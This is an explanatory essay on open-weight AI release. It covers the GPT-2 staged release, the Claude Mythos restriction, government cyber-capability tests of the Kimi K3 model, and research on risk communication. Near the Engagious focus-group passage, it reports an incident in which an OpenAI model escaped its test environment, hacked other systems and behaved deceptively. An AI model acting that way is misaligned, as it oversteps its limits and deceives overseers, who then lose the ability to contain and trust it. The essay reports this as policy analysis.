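Defenders of openness reply that outside scrutiny improves defences against social weaknesses too. Grover's developers released the model, which writes fake news articles, partly so that others could learn to detect such articles. A bank could use a voice-cloning model to test whether its staff fall for a fake call. The July 2026 industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, whose signatories include companies that profit from open models, cites open-source software to argue that transparency can be more secure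 than obscurity.

The reply is strongest for faults in the model itself. Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by how developers build a system from harm caused by what people do with it. Open code lets outsiders find a hidden bias or malicious code, and one participant recalled a closed deepfake program that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. But reading the code doesn't reveal who is using a program to make pornography, and if the program works as its developers intended, outsiders have no bug to fix.

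Scrutiny also helps against hacking, because defenders can use a model to find software flaws and patch them. But the patch has to reach users in time. In the Firefox experiment, GLM 5.3 built working attacks from fixes that users had not yet received. In biology, outsiders might discover that a published model gives dangerous advice about a virus, but they would still need a vaccine or treatment, and they couldn't remove the advice from copies already downloaded.

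## Have past warnings about release weakened later ones?

AI developers have also seen warnings about their own field followed by little evidence of harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released that version nine months later, after finding little sign of misuse. Opponents of restrictions on open weights still cite the episode. How much it should count against later warnings depends on what OpenAI predicted and on whether anyone would have noticed misuse if it had occurred.

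### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. It could continue an opening in the same style for a page or more, but only about half of its attempts were reasonable, even on familiar subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the larger ones, along with the training code and data.

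OpenAI didn't say how soon this would happen or how much damage it would do. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and accepted that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) discusses the policy of staged release that OpenAI adopted in May.

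Other groups were building similar models in the meantime. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and describes what happened from both sides. The table gives each model's size in parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.

| Date in 2019 | Publisher | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
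| May | OpenAI | GPT-2, 355 million |
| Late May | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Training code and smaller versions of Grover, which writes fake news |
| 20 August | OpenAI | GPT-2, 774 million |
| 22 August | Two students at Brown University | Their own copy of the full GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, a similar model, 1.6 billion |
| September | Grover's developers | The largest Grover |
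| 5 November | OpenAI | The full GPT-2, 1.5 billion |

The first version was only 8% of the size of the full one, as MIT Technology Review noted. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published on 20 August, reported that the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet published a full-size copy. The Brown students published theirs two days later. Google had given them the computing they used, worth about $500,000. One of them told Shevlane that most of it was wasted, and that a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. Google had a commercial reason to help, because people who built on these models would find it easiest to keep using its chips.

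Some companies cooperated with OpenAI. Hugging Face and the Israeli firm AI21 held back their larger models, although AI21 thought the fears about fake news were exaggerated. NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights. Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before someone with bad intentions could download a model similar to the full GPT-2.

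OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. Its research partners had shown that misuse was possible. A team at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

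The company added that it couldn't be aware of all threats. Its own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, and in August it had estimated that a useful detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts, a website with a million genuine posts would have 50,000 false alarms to check. Small-scale misuse of GPT-2 could easily have gone unnoticed.

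### A signal about later models

OpenAI's staff were also thinking about the models after GPT-2. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said withholding GPT-2 mattered because of possible misuse but was also "a symbolic thing". Cameron thought researchers had to start changing their publishing habits while the change still seemed like "a big joke", or they wouldn't be ready five years later, when changing them would be very important. OpenAI also wanted to go first. Google researchers had just suggested that a related model might generate long, realistic articles, and Cameron expected Google to publish in the usual way.

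OpenAI had given misuse as its reason for withholding GPT-2, so people judged the decision by whether misuse followed. A lack of misuse makes a prediction of misuse look wrong, but it doesn't discredit a decision to withhold a model as a rehearsal for more dangerous ones.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail, citing Russia's online disinformation during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously after the call but still leaned towards publishing.

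Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher told him that the model would probably do little harm, but that OpenAI was making an early attempt to establish caution as a norm. Leahy changed his mind immediately and kept the model private. It turned out to perform much worse than GPT-2, so his decision mattered little. The argument that persuaded him didn't require GPT-2 to be dangerous.

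Large companies became more cautious too. Shevlane reports that Google, Microsoft and Facebook quietly withheld models because of possible risks, although the researchers involved didn't give interviews. Cameron believed that OpenAI had changed how the press covered new models, and that companies therefore had to worry about bad publicity. If so, the GPT-2 warning made it easier to withhold some later models, though it also annoyed many researchers.

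### What the critics objected to

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) identifies three main disagreements behind disputes about publication: how serious the risks are, whether restricting release works, and what future systems will need. GPT-2's critics disagreed with OpenAI on all three.

Many thought GPT-2 was too unreliable and too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist. One researcher pointed out that it had beaten the previous record on a standard test of word prediction by only 0.8 points, and added, "So it's dangerous now." Because progress came in small steps, it was hard to explain why this model was dangerous and the previous one wasn't. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make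 and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Events gave more support to the critics' doubts about whether withholding works. A professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. A comparable copy took six months to appear. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought that withholding the model was itself dangerous because researchers couldn't use it to develop defences. His team and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own versions when they couldn't get the access they needed, so OpenAI's restrictions helped to cause some of the copying that undermined them.

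Part of the disagreement about future systems was over whether an early warning helps or harms a later one. OpenAI's staff wanted to practise on a fairly weak model because they expected dangerous ones soon. But an AI researcher whom Shevlane quotes, writing in 2020 about AI in general, feared that if researchers raised the prospect of human-level AI after every breakthrough, the public would "just stop taking us seriously".

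Critics also accused OpenAI of hype. Journalists had tried GPT-2 before other scientists could, and OpenAI was raising money at the time. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly call its model newly dangerous without also claiming a breakthrough, so researchers who cared about scientific credit took the warning as a boast. Others were less certain. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for publishing without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have.

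### From Llama to Mythos

More warnings followed the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in March 2023. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a surge of personalised spam and phishing. In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the risk of fraud, malware and harassment. Researchers and hobbyists were building on the model within weeks, but nobody publicly traced a large wave of attacks to it. In July Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2. The absence of a known wave is weak evidence against the warnings, because investigators can rarely tell which model wrote a fraudulent email.

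Anthropic offered much more evidence when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software first. It warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and that the consequences could be severe.

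OpenAI based its 2019 warning about GPT-2 on samples of text and a list of imagined misuses, while Anthropic based its later warning on real software flaws, some of which the maintainers had already patched. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic.

As in 2019, other groups soon tried to show that the model wasn't unique. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test by AISLE, a company that uses AI to find bugs. AISLE gave code from Anthropic's public examples to eight other models, and all eight spotted a memory bug that Anthropic had showcased. But spotting a bug in a short excerpt is easier than finding it in an entire operating system and building a working attack.

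Although Mythos was a closed model, its announcement also led to calls for limits on open ones. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected two days later in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalled that alarms about open weights after GPT-2 and GPT-4 "came and went", and complained that people were turning a specific worry about hacking into a general case against open models. By his rough estimate, running a model like Mythos would take 100 specialised chips and cost $10,000 a day, so publishing one would mostly help attackers who were already capable.

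Lambert didn't think the earlier alarms settled the matter. He called the threat to software "far more tangible" than the risks people had discussed with GPT-4, and accepted that hacking might make it "morally grey" to publish models above some level of ability. He acknowledged that open image models had already made non-consensual deepfakes easy to produce. So warnings about open models have not all been false alarms, even if the best-known ones about text models seemed to be.

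At least one open-source developer took Anthropic seriously despite the history of GPT-2. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it.

By July, Lambert (*6 months to live for open models*, 2026) thought it inevitable that an open model would soon match Mythos, but he still opposed a ban. He thought this wave of concern was more serious than earlier ones mainly because governments had begun to act against closed models, as with the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

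Official tests that summer suggested Anthropic was at least partly right about the spread of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

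| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Full control of the target in 41 exploit tasks | 0 | 20 on average |

The results come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the simulated network had no active defenders. Less than four months after Anthropic's announcement, a model due for open release could therefore attack a weak network by itself, but it was far behind the best closed models.

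It is harder to tell how much damage followed. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Attacks that AI ran at least partly on its own rose from 13 to 79. The counts include attacks that used closed models. They also depend on what people notice and report, so some of the increase may come from greater attention.

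In October 2026, so many critical software flaws were disclosed that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, connected the name with the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize". He also thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working". A disclosed flaw is not an attack, and a rush of disclosures may mean defenders are finding bugs before criminals do. The disclosures also provide little evidence about open weights in particular.

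### How much a quiet year should count

Someone who has heard several warnings and seen no harm can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a source's warnings are sound, meaning that the models it warns about are dangerous. If the warnings are sound, visible harm follows each one within a year 30% of the time. If they are unsound, people still see something that looks like the predicted harm 2% of the time.

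A quiet year is then slightly less likely if the warning was sound (70%) than if it wasn't (98%). The listener starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and multiplies them by 0.70/0.98 for each quiet warning. After four:

0.25 × (0.70/0.98)⁴ ≈ 0.065

That is a probability of about 6%. If only 5% of sound warnings led to visible harm, the ratio would be 0.95/0.98, and four warnings without visible harm would barely change the listener's mind.

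| Quiet warnings | Harm visible in 30% of sound cases | Harm visible in 5% of sound cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 11% | 19% |
| 4 | 6% | 18% |
| 8 | 2% | 16% |

So two people can see four warnings pass without visible harm and reasonably disagree about the fifth. For GPT-2, the lower figure seems more accurate, since fake text is hard to detect. Major cyberattacks are easier to notice, so several quiet years after a warning about hacking should reassure people more, and a serious attack should alarm them more. With the 30% and 2% figures, one visible harm multiplies the odds by 15, enough to cancel about eight warnings that no visible harm followed.

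The calculation assumes that all the warnings come from one source that is either reliable or not, but they came from companies, senators and independent researchers. It would be unfair to trust Anthropic less because a senator was wrong. The warnings also concerned very different models. A developer could have been wrong about GPT-2, which sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and right about a model that finds flaws in operating systems.

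A warning can also prevent the harm it describes, if people act on it. If Anthropic's partners fix their software in time, the attacks it feared won't happen and the warning may look exaggerated. This is a weak defense of the GPT-2 warning, because anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019.

A listener whose estimate of the chance of danger has fallen to 6% may still have reason to wait. In the earlier worked example, a 2% chance justified a year's delay when the test was perfect and no rival was likely to publish.

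### Evidence from weather warnings

Weather researchers have studied whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher rate of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. This suggests that people had begun to ignore warnings, although Simmons and Sutter didn't observe who took shelter.

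Surveys of residents have produced conflicting results. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such relationship among more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes missed the state in 1996, and found little sign that false alarms had made people less willing to evacuate.

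Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested the effect of false alarms in a laboratory in 2015. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

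These results may not carry over to AI. Residents learn within hours whether a tornado came and lose little time by sheltering, whereas a developer who withholds a model gives up months of use and may never find out whether the danger was real. AI researchers also discuss past warnings in detail, while the residents in Lim's surveys had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. False alarms might therefore weaken later warnings more among researchers than among the public, though none of these studies tested that.

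Neither OpenAI in 2019 nor Anthropic in April 2026 gave a probability or a date for the harm it warned of, so people can argue indefinitely about whether either warning was wrong.

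## What does research on risk communication predict?

A warning that gives no probability or date leaves listeners to judge the danger for themselves. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people make such judgments, mostly with members of the public and mostly about health, pollution and nuclear power. Very few have studied AI researchers, so applying their results to model release involves some guesswork.

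### Dread and expected deaths

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. A group of risk experts ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power 20th. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of people each one killed in a year, compared with 0.5 to 0.62 for the students and League members.

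Slovic traced the public's ratings to two main qualities. People dread a hazard when it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. They regard it as unknown when it is new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Of the two, dread was more closely related to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated.

Uncontrollable, irreversible harm should rank high on the dread scale. Irreversibility wasn't among the nine qualities in the original work, but later studies added two similar ones: the threat to future generations and the difficulty of reducing a risk. Slovic's results therefore suggest that the irreversibility argument should alarm the public more than a technical audience. A researcher who thinks in terms of expected deaths will ask how likely the harm is and how much of it this release would add. Irreversibility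 doesn't determine either quantity, but it still matters to the calculation because it removes the chance to act on later evidence.

The evidence for the well-known contrast between expert and public judgements of risk is limited. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, note that an early comparison used a mixed group of only 15 experts. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. Some of the apparent differences may come from the experts' social background rather than their knowledge.

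In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg argues that novelty has little influence on perceived risk and that Slovic's approach leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. He says experts see risks much as the public does, except that they give drastically lower ratings to risks they are responsible for managing. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) gives a 1994 example in which specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low but were as worried as the public about radon, a natural radioactive gas.

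AI researchers may make the same exception for their own field. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each participant rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do or cause. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value. The two groups largely agreed about some scenarios, including criminal use of AI. The experts may have seen less risk because they knew more, and they weren't judging whether anyone should publish a model.

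If Sjöberg's exception applies to AI, developers of open models would underrate the dangers of publishing weights. Employees of closed-model companies would see those dangers more clearly but underrate the dangers of their own services.

### Fear without a remedy

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, tried to explain why frightening messages often fail. Under Witte's "extended parallel process model", people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. People who are confident of both try to control the danger, while the others try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

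The irreversibility argument often presents a serious threat without convincing people that they can prevent it. Its proponents warn developers that a release could lead to a catastrophe nobody can undo, and ask them to withhold the model. But a developer who expects a rival to publish will doubt that withholding achieves anything, and a researcher outside the company can't withhold its model. Witte's model predicts that many of these people will dismiss the danger as exaggerated.

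They could also reject the advice without being afraid, by reasoning that waiting is worthless if a rival is certain to publish, as in the earlier worked example. Someone who reasons this way can still admit that the model is dangerous, which a person controlling their fear has a motive to deny.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some developers that every leading competitor has also agreed to wait. Both calm and frightened developers should then become more willing to delay, but only the frightened ones should rate the model as more dangerous than before, because they would no longer need to deny the danger.

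The evidence is mixed on whether frightening messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. Practical guides often draw this warning from Witte's work, as ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* does for health messages. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which would put the average recipient at about the 61st percentile of the comparison group. Messages with a statement about efficacy had a larger effect, but those without one still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired overall.

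Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of efficacy information separately across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Telling people that the recommended action works made frightening messages more effective, but telling them that they were able to do it made no significant difference.

| Type of frightening message | Average effect (standard deviations) | Source |
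|---|---|---|
| Includes any statement about efficacy | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Includes none | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| States that the action works | 0.35 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Doesn't mention whether it works | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
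| Casts doubt on whether it works | 0.23 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Concerns the environment or society | 0.06 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

Even messages that gave people reason to doubt the advice had a positive effect on average, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction of denial. But that average comes from only 17 comparisons, and some experiments fit Witte's model better. In a 2009 experiment by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, frightening messages about smoking had almost no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large one when it was high (0.81). In a much smaller experiment about bulimia by Sandi Smalec and Renee Klingle in 2000, the low-efficacy message backfired (−0.60).

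These results suggest that an advocate of withholding a model should spend more time showing that withholding works and less describing the catastrophe. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference in effect between moderately and highly frightening messages, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison. The advocate would need to explain, for instance, which competitors have agreed to wait, how long the delay would last and what defenders would do in the meantime. If nobody can supply such details, perhaps the argument shouldn't persuade people, and Witte's research offers no way to make it persuasive.

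Applying these experiments to model release is a large extrapolation. About 80% of the messages Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health, and about half of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. Most of the messages were meant to persuade people to protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated or using a condom, whereas the irreversibility argument is meant to persuade developers to give up something valuable to protect strangers. Messages about the environment or society are probably the closest match, and they had almost no effect in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, although Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.24.

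Changing people's attitudes may also do little to change their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. Likewise, a developer might come to sympathise with the case for delay and still release the model on schedule.

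### Identity and skill in reasoning

In research on climate change and gun control, the legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that warnings also fail because people judge a risk partly by what their group believes about it. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it may lose their trust, so people have more to gain from agreeing with their group than from being right.

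In 2012 Kahan and his colleagues reported a survey of 1,540 American adults in which those with better scientific knowledge and numerical skills were, overall, slightly less worried about climate change. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people dismissed climate change because they didn't understand the science. The most skilled people were also the most divided, because more skill went with slightly more concern among people who favoured equality and collective action, but with less concern among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

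A survey can't show that skill causes the division, so Kahan's team followed it with an experiment on 1,111 adults. Some participants saw a table of results from a trial of a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The obvious reading of the table was wrong, and the right answer required comparing two ratios. More numerate participants did better with the skin cream. With the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan interpreted this to mean that skilled people check the arithmetic only when they dislike the obvious answer.

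Other researchers dispute that interpretation. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in Sweden in 2021. They found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but found no evidence that numerate people did so more. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. People may also have good reason to check a result more carefully if it conflicts with much other evidence they have seen. Their politics would then appear to affect their arithmetic even if they cared only about the truth.

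This dispute matters for a technical audience, whose members are nearly all highly numerate. A more detailed technical case for withholding models could drive opponents and supporters further apart if Kahan is right, while better evidence should bring them closer together if the critics are right. None of these studies looked at AI researchers, and support for open models may not be an identity in Kahan's sense, since it doesn't divide people as neatly as American party politics.

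There are some signs that AI risk could become a matter of group loyalty. According to Field, people in online debates about it call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". Field's survey of AI experts also found that beliefs came in clusters. Some respondents tended to see AI as a controllable tool, to think that people can always switch it off, and to want AGI soon. Others tended to see it as an uncontrollable agent and to want more caution. But the clusters aren't good evidence of group loyalty, because the beliefs in each are also logically connected. For example, someone who thinks AI is easy to switch off has less reason to wait.

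People may also reject a danger because they dislike the proposed remedy. In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay described climate change to a small online sample of Americans, along with a policy to address it. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast of rising temperatures when the policy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. If open-source developers respond the same way, an advocate who begins by proposing a ban on open weights will make the danger harder to believe. The advocate might get a fairer hearing by proposing funding for defenders or early access for security researchers.

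### Warnings from interested parties

The source of a warning matters as well as its content. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One, about whether atomic submarines were feasible, was credited to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Trusted sources produced a net shift in opinion of about 23%, compared with about 7% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the argument better than its source.

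A source can also gain credibility by arguing against its own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed this in 1966 with statements attributed to a convicted criminal. He persuaded almost nobody when he argued that courts should have less power, but was highly persuasive when he argued for more.

Companies that sell access to closed models have an interest in warning about open ones, because free models take away some of their customers. These experiments suggest that audiences will give their warnings less weight than the same words from an academic or a developer of open models. This is an inference, because Hovland's and Walster's teams studied students and used topics far from AI. The same inference applies to reassurance, since a chip maker that profits when people run open models has an interest in saying they are safe.

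It can be rational to discount a warning from a source with a stake in the outcome. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous (odds of 0.25). If an independent laboratory would warn about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, its warning multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability to 67%. If a company that benefits from restrictions would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones, its warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 27%. The listener learns less from the company's warning, even if the company is sincere and correct.

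Evidence that outsiders can check largely avoids this problem. When Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, programmers could look at the code themselves, but they had to trust the company about what the model could do with undisclosed flaws. Sjöberg finds that trust in the science behind a claim matters much more to perceived risk than trust in the organisation making it. Letting independent researchers test its model may therefore help a company more than becoming more likeable.

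Recent experiments with chatbots give conflicting evidence about how much the source of an argument matters. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they thought they were talking to a machine. The effect seemed to depend on the quality of the arguments rather than on who made them. But a machine isn't necessarily an interested party. In an American experiment with 2,144 participants in December 2025 and January 2026, some people were warned before talking to ChatGPT that chatbots might be biased. The strongest warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. This is closer to the position of a closed-model company, because its critics regularly point out its motives.

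The public doesn't always trust AI executives either, even when they warn about their own products. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned dials to show their reactions. The script in the first round cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

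For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible, and many were horrified. The incident may not explain the whole shift, because the script had changed in other ways, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The incident was also evidence about how well a developer contained its own model, not about the danger of publishing weights.

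### Tests of AI-risk arguments

In a 2022 pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers scored each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The participants preferred technical material written by machine-learning researchers for their colleagues. *More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first overall. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about AI systems that seek power ranked last, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra also did badly, although both were popular among people already worried about AI. In their comments, participants objected to philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted to hear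 from AI researchers and see empirical evidence.

When Gates and Burns published these results, one reader objected that Steinhardt's essays barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Participants may have preferred the essays because they contained little to disagree with. Gates and Burns didn't ask whether any of the material changed participants' minds, so a high score might mean only that a text was pleasant to read.

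The rating of a talk by Gates counts against this objection, because the talk was rated almost as highly as Steinhardt's essays although it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout. But the participants probably knew that Gates was running the survey and would be paying them. Another reader suggested giving researchers the same texts under different authors' names, to find out how much the ratings depended on the authors' standing in the field. This would be useful because the participants' preference for "technical" writing may partly be a preference for people they respect.

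Field's respondents later made similar complaints. One wrote of the assigned text, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected that it extended a trend on a graph into the future without justification. Such readers are likely to resist the second premise of the irreversibility argument, that people may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release. An advocate can't provide direct evidence of a danger that nobody has found, but can show how often developers have missed important abilities in earlier models. That gives researchers a rate they can check instead of speculation.

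Newcomers seem easier to persuade than people who know the arguments. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the case at Harvard that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event.

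| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups started with similar estimates, so a difference in initial worry doesn't explain why the people more familiar with the subject were unmoved. They had probably already heard most of the arguments and taken them into account. The irreversibility argument has the same problem with developers who have known for years that nobody can recall published weights.

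The result for experts rests on two people who lowered their estimates. The "experts" were people who claimed expert knowledge of the arguments, and they may not have been AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and there was no comparison group. Some people may have given higher answers afterwards because they felt the speaker expected it.

Written arguments have moved the wider public less. The research group AI Impacts tested several on about 570 people. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports that participants' risk estimates rose by an average of 1.3% when they saw no counterarguments. When they saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a post about the study, thought the arguments seemed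 incomplete because they had no concrete examples. The Engagious focus groups suggest the same.

None of these tests targeted policymakers or required participants to decide whether to publish a model. Engagious asked its groups about six policies, and they supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. One would require companies to have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. No company can turn off downloaded copies, so a strict version of this policy would prohibit open weights. The participants may therefore have endorsed the conclusion of the irreversibility argument without hearing the argument.

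## How did biologists respond to similar arguments about publication?

Biologists have had to decide whether to publish findings that might help someone start a pandemic. In the best-known case, a US advisory board recommended in 2011 that two research teams remove key details from their papers on bird flu, then reversed its advice in March 2012. The scientists involved generally accepted that a journal can't take back a published result. They disagreed about how dangerous these results were, what would be lost by keeping details secret, whether secrecy was practical, and who had the right to ask for it.

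### The H5N1 papers

By 2012, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. It rarely infected humans and didn't spread easily between them, but health officials feared that it might evolve to. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded research on how that could happen. By autumn 2011, two teams had produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a rough substitute for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Tokyo submitted one to *Nature*.

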